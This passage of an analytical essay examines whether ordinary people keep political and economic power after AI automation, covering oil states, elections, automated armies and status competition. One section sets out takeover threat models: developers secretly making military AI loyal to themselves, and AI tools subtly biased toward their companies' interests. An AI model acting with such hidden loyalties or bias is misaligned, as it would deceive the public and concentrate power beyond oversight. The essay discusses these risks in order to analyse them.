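Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024) extends the argument about the vote to nearly everything a state does for its citizens. Laine thinks states have treated people better over the past few centuries partly because of Enlightenment morals and partly because states became rich enough to help, but he puts most emphasis on self-interest. To keep up with its rivals, an industrial state needed educated workers, prosperous customers and enough freedom for science to flourish, whereas a feudal lord did better by taking all he could from illiterate peasants.

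After full automation, a state would gain little by exploiting people or by educating them. It would gain more power by spending money on AI. Laine concludes that people would then depend on the benevolence of the state or of rich owners, and that they should try to secure it while they still have something to bargain with.

Laine has since stressed that his main concern in the essay was humanity's position as a whole and whether individuals could still change anything. Many readers had taken the essay as advice on saving money, or as a complaint that some people would be richer than others.

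Talent has been one way for people without money to gain power. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. Talented people are surprisingly hard for the rich to hire, because they are rare, difficult to recognise and often committed to their own projects. By contrast, anyone who could pay for the chips could copy an AI that does research. Laine therefore expects most routes from obscurity to power to close. He thinks politics might be least affected, because people may insist on human politicians.

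Drago named this problem in *The Intelligence Curse*, and Drago and Laine (2025) expanded the idea into a series of essays with the same title. They argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Drago and Laine question the common reply that some jobs are safe because, for example, parents will always want human teachers. They accept that parents may want them, but doubt that anyone would pay, since a government with no use for educated workers has less reason to fund schools, and parents without wages have no money for fees.

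The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme case that he considers a tail risk. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and had customary obligations to them. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make household robots. The robots grow the family's food and make its clothes, so the family no longer needs staff or customers. Since it sells nothing, the government has no sales, wages or profits to tax.

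Long before that point, governments might lose income tax just as more people needed welfare. Carvalho expects them to make a deal with AI companies to replace the lost revenue, which would give the companies a say in government spending. A foreign AI company could also use a version of the strike, withdrawing its AI workers to punish a country whose firms relied on them.

He also expects protest to become harder. He cites research finding that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest, and that the purchases reduce unrest.

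These arguments probably give too much weight to economic self-interest. Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who will never work again, such as patients with dementia. Other voters have reason to support this spending because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least when most voters are still workers.

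### The evidence from oil states

Some governments already get much of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. In a 1970 essay on Iran, Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier states" for those that receive large payments from abroad, mostly for oil. Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that later scholars summed up the political consequence as "no representation without taxation", reversing an old slogan. A government that does not need to tax people can more easily ignore them, buy off its critics or pay police to silence them.

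Drago and Laine think AI could make every government less dependent on its people's labour for revenue, as oil does in some countries. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, so rich countries as a group are still far from relying on the profits of AI companies.

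Governments with oil money do not always neglect their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

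Drago and Laine use a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. Oman's rulers built a welfare state because they had reason to fear a revolt, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well. But Drago and Laine expect that, with AI, surveillance would expose most plots and cheap drones could defeat an uprising, so a future ruler might have no revolt to fear.

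Cross-country studies disagree about whether oil prevents democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) argues that most earlier comparisons could not establish cause and effect. A country might depend on oil because a bad government had ruined its other industries, or some lasting feature of the country might explain both its oil dependence and its politics. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and controlled for lasting differences between countries. They found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that many of their results suggested it made them more democratic.

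Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, however, countries without significant production became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, the gap was fivefold.

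They also object to one of Haber and Menaldo's arguments, that most countries reliant on resources had become more democratic over time, because the rest of the world had done so faster. Countries reliant on resources may have become more democratic sooner without that reliance, and only a comparison with countries that don't rely on resources can show whether it slowed them down.

The date of the change supports the rentier theory. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and the money began to reach the rulers. By analogy, it would matter whether governments or private companies collected the income from AI. But the analogy is imperfect, because governments that received little oil money could still tax their citizens' wages, whereas after full automation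 there might be few wages to tax.

Smith and Waldner are more sceptical than Andersen and Ross. They argue that the resource curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it disappears once they correct for the unusual way these small states survived. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, as have Indonesia and Mexico. Oil income arguably helped fund decades of democracy in Venezuela.

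Norway is the most encouraging case. It has put its oil income into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and remains one of the world's healthiest democracies. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns against expecting other countries to copy it. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

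On balance, oil seems to have helped some dictators stay in power since about 1980, and there is little sign that it destroys established democracies. This is good news for rich democracies, but the large reservation is that no government has yet been able to do without its citizens' work and obedience, even when oil has freed it from needing their taxes. Norwegians still work and pay income tax, and even the Gulf monarchies need human soldiers and officials.

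### Rulers who need fewer helpers

The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, but he did not rule "through, or in alliance with, any independent social class", according to the sociologist Theda Skocpol, whom Smith and Waldner quote. Few people had a stake in defending him. He fled during mass protests in January 1979, and the government he left behind fell the next month, when the army's commanders declared their forces neutral.

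To stay in power, a ruler needs the support of generals and officials, known as the ruling coalition, who depend on their own subordinates. Anyone planning a coup also needs other people's support. Each officer wants to end up on the winning side, so the plot can collapse as soon as a few begin to doubt that it will succeed.

A ruler who needs fewer people to carry out an order runs less risk of being stopped by a refusal. Suppose a president orders 100 commanders to arrest the opposition, and the plan fails if any one of them refuses. If each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95^100, or less than 1%. With ten commanders, it is about 60%. The example is simplified, since real plots can survive some refusals and real commanders influence each other.

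Large projects have needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours. Rose Hadshar, the Forethought researcher, told Qureshi that this need for cooperation "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". She expects AI to remove that limit, so a few people could carry out plans that almost everyone else finds abhorrent.

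80,000 Hours describes several ways that someone might gain control of an automated army. A government could openly train military AI systems to obey the head of state instead of the law. A developer could secretly make them loyal to its own leaders, and later systems might inherit that loyalty. A country or company with much better hackers than anyone else could also take over many systems at once. The force might not have to be large, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

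AI soldiers would not necessarily be more obedient than human ones. Copies of the same model would probably all obey an order or all refuse it. If developers trained the model to reject illegal orders, it could be a stronger check on a president than any human army. If they trained it to obey the president, it would be no check at all. (Rulers would also have to worry about AI systems that obeyed nobody.)

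Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but every mature democracy so far has had human soldiers, so this record is not strong evidence about whether coups would stay rare if armies were automated.

### Elections that decide very little

Qureshi raised the objection that people fought for generations to win the vote, and that any attempt to abolish it in a country like the United States would cause outrage. Hadshar agreed, and said she did not expect Americans to lose the vote. She thinks elections might continue while the important decisions move elsewhere.

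In the scenario she described, voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, but small groups within the parties narrow their options before election day by picking the candidates, as they do now. These groups increasingly rely on AI systems run by large technology companies, and the systems are biased towards candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. The companies also influence whether voters think AI systems deserve rights.

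Elected politicians could come to depend on the companies in a similar way. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the president proposes in 2032 to block a merger between two AI companies. Economic models predict that blocking it would cause a collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The AI systems that produced the prediction run on technology from one of the merging companies. Nobody has violated the constitution, and the evidence of bias is too subtle for outsiders to find.

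Elections every four years are a reasonable check on a government that takes years to change anything, but they would also become less effective if decades of technical progress happened between one election and the next.

Hadshar's claim is hard to test because a country in her scenario would look much like a healthy democracy from the outside. She concedes that the scenario is far more extreme than anything in history, and says she would not be very concerned about it if AI stopped improving now. She also thinks that most people would lose from extreme power concentration, and that if AI tools helped them coordinate quickly, the majority could instead become more powerful than ever.

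### What could keep votes powerful

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that democracy need not end when labour loses its value. They say people can have real power because they are necessary for production or because they are able to destroy things. Full automation would remove the first kind of power but not necessarily the second, which AI might spread more widely by making biological weapons easier to engineer. They imagine a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They are not recommending this, and hope people could have enough power to demand a say without being able to devastate the world.

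Some writers compare the loss of political influence to the loss of physical fitness. People used to stay fit by working, and when work became less physical, many became obese. The remedy was to go to the gym rather than return to farm work. Similarly, people might find new ways to share power once having a job no longer gives them a share automatically.

The argument refutes the claim that democracy cannot outlast the usefulness of labour, but it is much less convincing as a plan. A strike works only if many people join, so it tends to favour demands with wide support. It also does limited damage and can be called off quickly. One person with a grievance could release a virus, and nobody could then stop it from spreading. Governments would have good reason to respond to such threats with more surveillance, which would weaken ordinary opposition too. Trammell and Patel themselves note that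 a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress revolutions much more easily.

They argue more convincingly that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments now hesitate to tax the rich heavily for fear of discouraging work and enterprise. That reason would disappear if machines did the work. Voters also tend to think people deserve inherited wealth less than they deserve their wages.

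Democracy might also last because it already exists. Political institutions often outlive the conditions that produced them, since people organise their lives around them and come to see them as right. Norway's democracy, for example, survived the arrival of oil money. Many of the most powerful people, including politicians, judges and the owners of other companies, would also lose out if a few AI developers took control, so they have reason to defend the present rules.

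But institutions can survive after losing their power. The British monarchy still has its palaces and ceremonies, although kings and queens stopped governing long ago. Elections could also continue without having any real power. Laine also sees a danger in competition between countries. A state that spent generously on its citizens might fall behind one that spent everything on AI, and it would face pressure to do the same even if its voters and leaders both disliked the idea.

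In the United States, the AI industry still seems to have reason to care about voters. Both industry-backed campaign groups and groups that favour safety rules were active in the November 2026 midterm elections. Neither side would have had much reason to take part if votes already counted for little.

Their involvement is only weak evidence about what would happen after full automation. Most voters in 2026 still had jobs or lived with someone who did, and the government still depended on their taxes. Laine and Hadshar would both expect elections to work fairly normally at this stage. A harder test will be whether the new Congress can pass binding rules that the largest AI companies oppose.

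## Do people still compete for rank when material needs are met?

People may want to be wealthier than others for its own sake, as well as for the income and influence that relative wealth brings. Alexander's joke about the moons works because it sounds absurd to mind that a neighbour's moon is 20% bigger. If people would mind anyway, economic growth will do little to satisfy them, as Hirsch argued.

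Nobody has studied a society in which everyone's needs are met. The best evidence comes mostly from people in rich countries, many of whom have enough to live on.

### Choosing between income and rank

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between two worlds. In the first, you might earn $50,000 while everyone else earns $25,000. In the second, you earn $100,000 while everyone else earns $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, 48% of the 257 staff, faculty members and students they surveyed at Harvard's School of Public Health chose the world in which they earned less but were ahead of everyone else.

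That is a large share, though they gave up nothing by making that choice. Some may also have wanted a higher rank only to outbid others for scarce goods such as a harbour view.

Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, tried to rule out that reasoning by telling 4,934 Americans that prices would be the same in both worlds. They also varied what other people believed about the participant's income. For example, a participant might choose between earning $100,000 with everyone knowing it and earning $90,000 with everyone thinking it was $120,000. On average, participants would give up 0.16% of their income to make their peers 1% poorer, and 0.26% to have others think them 1% richer. For someone earning $50,000 a year, that is about $80 and $130.

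The wish to look rich can explain both figures, because a given income looks more impressive when others earn less. Bottan and colleagues estimate that privately knowing one is richer matters at most 19% as much as being seen as richer, and it may not matter at all.

These results come from a version of the experiment that paid participants for correctly guessing what most others would choose. When the researchers asked people directly about their own preferences, the average participant wanted others to think they were poorer. Bottan and colleagues attribute this to a taboo against vanity. They are probably right, but people may also overestimate how vain others are, in which case the guesses would exaggerate the desire for status.

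How much people care about rank depends on the good. The blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes Solnick and Hemenway's 1998 finding that attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and holiday time was the least. It also quotes their 2005 survey, in which health and safety ranked near the bottom. Bottan and colleagues' results partly agree. Their participants cared most about how others saw their grades, less about how others saw their income, and least about how safe others thought their car was.

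If health is one of the least positional goods, AI could give people much of what they want without changing anyone's rank. A cure for dementia would be worth about as much to a patient if the neighbours could get it too.

Other results conflict. *Mea Culpa* cites a finding that women care more than men about relative income, but also Solnick and Hemenway's report that gender, age and income made no significant difference. In Bottan and colleagues' experiment, participants wanted others to think well of their grades, but they also preferred their peers to get better grades. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply want to be cleverer than those around them, and the researchers suggest that the benefits of living among educated people outweigh the loss of rank.

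### Learning where one stands

Data on people's actual lives also suggest that they care about position. Bottan and colleagues cite several studies, including Erzo Luttmer's from 2005, which find that people with a given income tend to have lower well-being when their neighbours' average income is higher. Bottan and colleagues note that such studies cannot separate the pain of being poorer than one's neighbours from the pain of looking poorer.

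An experiment at the University of California gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) told a random subset of employees about a new website that listed everyone's pay, then surveyed all employees. The message doubled the share of people who used the site, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department. Employees who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and more likely to look for another job, while those above the median became no more satisfied.

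Nobody's pay had changed, so the dissatisfaction must have come from the comparison. But a low salary may also be a sign that an employer undervalues or cheats someone, and resenting that is different from wanting rank. An equal dividend from an automated economy would not cause this kind of resentment. The one-sided result also casts doubt on whether people enjoy being ahead. If losing rank hurts and gaining it brings little joy, people have more reason to avoid the bottom than to reach the top.

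*Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. It examines whether people's satisfaction follows their income or their rank in the national income distribution. Within one country, the two are almost impossible to tell apart, because a higher income nearly always means a higher rank. Comparing countries helps separate them, because an income that is high in a poor country may be low in a rich one.

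When the analysis included both income rank and absolute income, moving from the bottom to the top of a country's income distribution was associated with a gain of about 0.97 points in how people rated their lives on a ten-point scale. That is roughly twice the difference between having a full-time job and being unemployed. Absolute income had no statistically significant independent link to these ratings.

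Being richer may still help, because the comparison holds constant several things that national wealth pays for, such as health spending. When the researchers left out the country-level factors, absolute income did matter. The data are also observational, so happier people may simply earn more. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues contradict themselves on the most relevant point here, reporting in their results section that rank mattered more in poorer countries and in their discussion that it mattered less. They found the link with rank in both richer and poorer countries, so it at least does not seem to disappear as countries get rich.

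They also tested whether it matters how much more the people above someone earn. In 79 of the 88 countries they could test in the latest round, the best model used only the numbers of people who earned more and less. On this model, a person who earns $20,000 is no worse off if the two people above her earn $40,000 and $50,000 than if they earn $30,000 and $40,000.

If people judge their position by rank alone, a trillionaire becoming a quadrillionaire does not change anyone else's sense of position. Full automation would affect rank mainly by reordering people. A surgeon with no savings might fall from near the top of the distribution to the large group living on the same public allowance, while a less skilled neighbour who owned shares would move up. The average rank would stay the same, because whenever one person falls past another, the other rises.

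*The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness* (Sommet and Elliot, 2022) combined local measures of inequality with surveys of more than 13,000 Americans and found that the effect of local inequality on happiness was equivalent to zero. The result would be the same if people cared only about rank, because a wider gap between rich and poor leaves their order unchanged. The finding is therefore not evidence that people don't care about position.

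### Wanting what others cannot have

Some people may want a thing more because somebody else is going without it. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, express this idea in a formula:

value to the buyer = v + α × (largest unmet desire in excess of v)

Here v is what the object is worth to the buyer for its own sake, and α is how much she enjoys having what others want. Suppose a print is worth $4 to her for its own sake, someone who cannot buy it would value it at $10, and α is 0.5. The print is then worth $4 + 0.5 × ($10 − $4) = $7 to her. If the excluded person would value it at only $3, it remains worth $4, because nobody envies her.

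They tested the idea in four experiments with real money. The first two offered a T-shirt made for the lab, and the other two offered a print of a painting by one of the researchers. The second experiment was an auction. In the others, participants stated the most they would pay, and could then buy at a randomly drawn price if it was below that figure. This gives people a reason to be honest, since their answer cannot raise the price they pay.

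| Experiment | Participants | People excluded at random | Effect on offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. T-shirt, sale | 118 | One to three per group | Median of $5.00, against $2.50 with no exclusion |
| 2. T-shirt, auction | 274 | One to three per group | Average $0.78 higher |
| 3. Print, online | 446 | Up to three others, by coin flips | Average $0.68 higher with three coins than with one, if the others wanted the print at least as much |
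| 4. Print, online | 100 | 40 of the 100 | Median of $6.00, against $4.00 with no exclusion |

The second and third experiments also tested the explanation. In the second, bids were much closer to those in an ordinary auction when the people excluded were those who wanted the shirt least. In the third, exclusion made no difference when participants knew that the others wanted the print no more than they did. If people had merely taken scarcity as a sign of quality, knowing how much others wanted the print should not have mattered.

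In *What will be scarce?*, a 2026 essay on work after automation, Imas writes that exclusion roughly doubled what people would pay. The median did roughly double in the first experiment, but it rose by only half in the fourth, which was larger than a lab group and fully anonymous. In the third experiment, among participants who knew that others wanted the print at least as much, only 51% offered more as the number of possible exclusions rose, while 29% did not change their offer and 20% offered less.

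The online participants bought their prints anonymously, which seems to conflict with Bottan and colleagues' finding that people mostly want to be seen as rich. But a buyer might still want to show off later by hanging the print on the wall and telling visitors about it. Bottan and colleagues also asked about income as a whole, and people might privately enjoy owning a rare object without enjoying the thought of a larger salary.

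Imas and Graelin Mandel have since studied whether machines can supply this kind of exclusivity. Imas reports that in their experiment with art prints, being the only copy rather than one of many raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-made art by 21%. (He told Patel that there was no effect at all for AI art.) He thinks buyers see anything made by AI as reproducible, whatever the seller promises.

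On these figures, AI-made objects also offer exclusivity, but less than human-made ones. A buyer who wants something nobody else has could buy two unique AI-made objects instead of one human-made object, if they were cheap enough. Human makers would have to rely on whatever extra value buyers still see in their work.

Other studies disagree about how much people care who made a work. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that viewers rated art labelled as AI-made lower even when AI had only assisted a human artist. But Abel and Johnson (2025), in *Would you read a story written by a machine?*, warn that people may say they prefer human work but not pay more for it. They conclude from an experiment with an AI-generated story that human authorship may matter less to readers than readers think.

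### Can the wish for status keep people in work?

Imas believes these tastes will create jobs in the relational sector he described to Patel. He starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now, although farms produce far more food. People could eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on other things, and workers moved into jobs providing those things.

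When machines make goods cheaper, two effects can shift a household's spending toward human services. Through the price effect, the same goods take up less of its budget. Through the income effect, the household is better off, and richer people want different things. Suppose a household spends $50 of every $100 on manufactured goods and $50 on human services. If the price of goods halves, it can buy the same goods for $25. If it then spends $20 of the saving on services and $5 on more goods, services' share of its spending rises from 50% to 70%.

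Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimated that income effects account for more than 75% of such shifts between sectors. This matters for his forecast because price effects depend on some work being harder to automate than other work, and AI might remove that difference. Income effects could still move spending towards human services if richer people preferred them. Imas thinks they would, partly because the desire to have what others lack is comparative, so no amount of wealth satisfies it.

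What rich people buy now provides some support for this. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, but the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also points to Starbucks, which could easily automate coffee making. The company tried running its cafés with more machines and fewer workers, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

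Trammell replied in a comment under the essay that how the rich spend today doesn't reliably show how people will spend in a richer future. Since the Dark Ages, the rich have spent more on human performers than the poor have. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. They have spent the money on new products instead, as in his Mongolian example.

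Imas replies that his claim is narrower. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that human work will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He counts nearly 50 million American jobs in sectors such as care, education and hospitality.

Those jobs support the argument only weakly. The experiments concern the pleasure of owning something that other people want and cannot get, and few patients choose a nurse for that reason. Patients may want a human nurse because they trust her or enjoy her company, but experiments with T-shirts and art prints don't show how much they would pay for that. Many of these jobs may also exist because no machine can do them yet.

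Demand for exclusivity on its own might not create many jobs either, though it could make a few makers very well paid. In the fourth experiment, a seller whose costs were at least $2 a print would have made more profit by turning away 40% of customers at random, and would probably have needed fewer people to make the prints.

### An income or a bargaining position?

Suppose Imas is right and millions of people make a living by cooking, teaching and performing for owners of capital. They would have an income, but they would have economic agency only if their refusal to work deprived their customers of something important.

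If the human cook on an automated estate quit, a robot would make the owner's dinner. The owner would miss the cook's company, or the prestige of employing a human, until he hired someone else. If most people depended on jobs like this, he would have plenty of applicants, so the cook would face competition from other people even though being human protected him from competition with machines.

Famous artists, trusted therapists and others whom customers ask for by name would be in a better position. People with personal access to the powerful would be too, because they could influence them as tutors and favourites have sometimes influenced kings. This influence would depend on staying in favour, and because it would belong to individuals, it would do little for the majority.

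A strike could even work against the strikers. If 40% of human cooks stopped work, households that still had one would have something that others wanted and could not get. On Imas and Madarász's theory, this would make those households value their cooks more, and they could offer them more to stay. Employers in an ordinary strike also have reason to pay strike-breakers, but the strike does not make the product itself more desirable.

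The jobs might do more for people's political agency, because governments could tax the wages. If wages remained a substantial part of national income, governments would still depend partly on workers for revenue, which would weaken the comparison with oil states. But those wages would ultimately come from the owners of capital, so a government that needed the revenue would also have reason to keep the owners spending. Teachers and nurses could be especially exposed, because the public often pays for their work. Their jobs would depend on the majority's political influence, so the jobs could not replace that influence if it were lost.

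Imas himself says that a tailor or teacher valued for the human touch "may still be selling relational labor to capital". He predicts where spending and employment will go, and does not claim that workers would gain power. Workers would have even less reason to expect a gain in case B, because their rich customers would no longer control the economy that paid for the service.

### Many ladders instead of one

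Critics of the worry about rank argue that people do not have to compete on wealth. Freed from work, people might care more about their standing in a choir, a chess club or a circle of friends. Everyone could then be good at something, and few would pay attention to who owned the most shares.

More people can rank highly when there are more activities to compete in. If everyone competes in a single activity, only 10% of people can be in the top tenth. If everyone competes in ten, and a person's rank in one is independent of their rank in the others, each person has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of being in the top tenth of at least one. The chance would be higher if people chose activities that suited them, and lower if the same people tended to win at everything.

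Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' data partly support the reply. The link between income rank and life satisfaction was about 80% smaller in the countries with the most civic engagement than in those with the least. They measured civic engagement by volunteering, helping others and involvement in the community. The link was more than three times as strong in the most materialistic countries as in the least materialistic. According to the University of Oxford's *Income rank predicts wellbeing worldwide, but social capital can buffer its effects* (2026), earning less than one's neighbours hurts far less when community and belonging provide "alternative sources of meaning and status".

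But volunteering is not the same as competing for another kind of rank, so the data fit equally well with the idea that people with close ties to others think less about rank of any kind. The link with income rank also persisted everywhere the researchers looked. Among individuals, it was only 46% smaller for the most civically engaged than for the least, and the most engaged may already have been more cheerful.

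Card and colleagues' experiment suggests that local comparisons can also hurt. The employees who visited the pay website mostly looked up people in their own department, not the university's highest earners. Splitting one large contest into many small ones puts people in closer contact with their rivals. For example, someone who comes last in a chess club sees the winners every week.

Wealth might also lose prestige if it no longer reflected talent or effort. When machines do all the work, a large fortune may show only that its owner or an ancestor held the right shares early enough. Hereditary aristocrats, however, kept their prestige for centuries without having earned their land. Money can also buy advantages in other kinds of competition, such as better coaching for a chess player or a better concert hall for a choir.

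Separate hierarchies could probably relieve much of the unhappiness that comes from low income rank, especially in places with a strong community life, but they would not restore agency. A chess player who is tired of losing can leave the club, and the winners then have no power over him. He cannot escape the power of the wealthy in the same way if they own the machines that feed him and choose who governs him.

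## If everyone is rich, what does a smaller share cost?

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal coined the word "underclass" in 1963 in *Challenge to Affluence*, according to michael-dean-k in *agi-economics*, when people worried that automation would destroy common jobs. The current fear is that AI will create a permanent underclass and that people have two or three years left to escape it. Scott Alexander observes that poor people aren't spreading this idea, which appeals instead to well-off people in Silicon Valley, who are afraid that only the oligarchs of the future will have a good time.

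### A small share of a very large economy

Alexander's free moons were a joke about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. After some readers objected to the example, Alexander put the argument more plainly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew a hundredfold, someone with $25,000 in the stock market now would have $2.5 million. Someone with no savings would need help, but 1% of that larger economy would equal the whole economy today. If growth reached a millionfold, as it might once people used the resources of the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans currently redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

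He thinks some savings are sensible, because people in the first industries that AI disrupts could run out of money before the growth arrives. He also grants that a literal oligarch would have options that nobody else has. But he doubts that moving from a six-figure fortune to an eight-figure one would get a person "much more than pride".

In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander expected governments to redistribute less once cheap AI labour removed a reason to look after their citizens. This is consistent with his later figures, since redistribution could fall by more than 90% and still amount to 1%.

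Some replies to Rudolf Laine's essay on capital after AGI made a similar point. Someone who saves half her income today may have to live in a cheap flat instead of a nice house, and she will notice the difference every day. If those savings later let her own a whole planet, with superintelligent servants, instead of half a planet, it is hard to say what she would use the other half for.

These arguments work well for goods that machines can make in any quantity. But even a person who feels no envy may want something in fixed supply, or have aims that could use up any amount of resources. She may also have to live under rules that richer people can change.

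### Bidding for a beach house

Suppose 1,000 people want to live on a beach with room for 100 houses, and each would spend up to a quarter of her income on rent. The houses go to the 100 people with the highest incomes. If the 101st person earns $200,000, the rent has to be a little over $50,000 a year to keep her out. If everyone's income then rises a thousandfold, the 101st person earns $200 million, the rent rises to a little over $50 million, and the same 100 people live on the beach.

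Next, suppose one resident misses the boom and still earns $1 million a year, so the most she will pay is $250,000. She loses the house, although nobody has taken any money from her and she can buy as much food and clothing as before.

Alexander's $2.5 million would buy far more machine-made goods than $25,000 does now, but in an auction for a beach house it would be worth only as much as $25,000 is today. Most people would do worse, because they now pay their rent from a salary they would no longer have.

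A smaller share of wealth matters more when people want something that has no substitute. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario for the coming decades, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by the late 2030s. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, described life at that point in an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for 80,000 Hours. Robots have built new apartment buildings, and everyone who wants a nice house has one. That would be enough for many people. But a woman who wants to stay in the town where her parents live could still be outbid if richer people want to live there too, because robots cannot put every new house near her parents.

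How a government calculates a public income would therefore matter a great deal. In *AI 2040*, every American receives a "citizen's dividend" that rises with the production of computing power. Alexander, who helped write it, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the dividend grows from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A dividend that grows as fast as the economy preserves its recipients' place in the auction. If it only followed the price of food and clothing, they would fall further behind every year, even if they could still buy as much of both as before.

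Relative wealth can also matter because of how other people choose. Someone who does not care about rank may still find that landlords, clubs and possible partners prefer richer candidates, which gives her a practical reason to want more money than others.

### Aims that could use a whole planet

The half-planet argument depends on how quickly extra resources stop adding to a person's satisfaction. Economists represent this with a utility function, a formula that assigns a level of satisfaction to each level of resources. The table below shows how much satisfaction a person loses when she loses half her resources. R is her resources before the loss, as a multiple of a comfortable income today. Each formula has its own units, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

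| Utility function | Loss from falling from R = 2 to 1 | Loss from falling from R = 1,000,000 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly satiated: 1 − 1/R | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Logarithmic: log₁₀ R | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Linear: R | 1 | 500,000 |

Under the first formula, a person with a million times today's income has almost everything she could want, so losing half that income would leave her barely worse off. The half-planet argument assumes something like this.

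Economists often use the logarithmic formula instead. It also has diminishing returns, since each extra planet adds less than the one before. But halving a person's wealth reduces her well-being by the same amount at every level, so going from a planet to half a planet is as bad as going from $50,000 a year to $25,000. A person with these preferences could reasonably live on half her income for a year now in exchange for a year with a whole planet instead of half of one. If she would keep the planet for centuries, she would gain far more from saving than she gave up. The argument therefore works only if returns diminish faster than the logarithm implies.

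The linear formula has no diminishing returns. Preferences that behave roughly like this are called scope-sensitive, because their satisfaction grows in proportion to the resources spent on them. Altruistic projects are the clearest example. If it costs $1,000 to save one person's sight, $1 million will save the sight of a thousand people, and the donor has no reason to care less about the last person than about the first.

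A modest fortune could do a lot to advance such aims. The world's wealth is about $500 trillion, so someone with $1 million owns two-billionths of it. If people divided five billion galaxies in proportion to their wealth, she would get ten. But she needs her own share only if whoever would otherwise control those galaxies would use them differently. Her ten galaxies would matter a great deal if no other owner wanted to prevent suffering, but would add little if most did.

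Aims like these also explain why some people object to extreme inequality even when everyone is comfortable. One critic compares a handful of people owning galaxies to an AI that leaves the solar system alone and turns the rest of the universe into paperclips. In both cases nobody on earth would go hungry, but almost everything good that could have existed elsewhere would be missing. The comparison is fair only if the owners would waste their galaxies. An owner might instead fill hers with flourishing people, but her neighbours on earth would have no way to make sure that she did.

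Selfish wants might also become harder to satisfy. Today even a huge fortune can't buy much extra intelligence, energy or lifespan. If future technology made these available, people who now feel they have enough money might find much more to spend it on.

### Buying influence over the rules

Being rich in absolute terms does not protect against someone much richer. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander imagines the American economy growing by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years, China's economy is about a thousand times its original size. If the two started out equal, America's is now nine times the size of China's, and Alexander thinks the United States could then easily crush its rival.

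Something similar could happen inside a country. Suppose 1,000 citizens can each spend $1,000 on politics, and one magnate can spend $1 million, as much as all of them together. If the citizens become a thousand times richer and the magnate becomes a million times richer, they can spend $1 billion in total and he can spend $1 trillion. Their share of the spending has dropped from half to about 0.1%. In real campaigns, influence doesn't rise in proportion to spending, and the citizens still have 1,000 votes to his one. But money also pays for lobbyists, media and legal action between elections.

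A relative loss can become an absolute one if the magnate can buy a law that cuts the public dividend, because the citizens then keep their thousandfold gain only as long as he lets them. Alexander's calculation shows that little redistribution would be needed to keep everyone comfortable, but the people who would have to pay for it could be the ones writing the rules.

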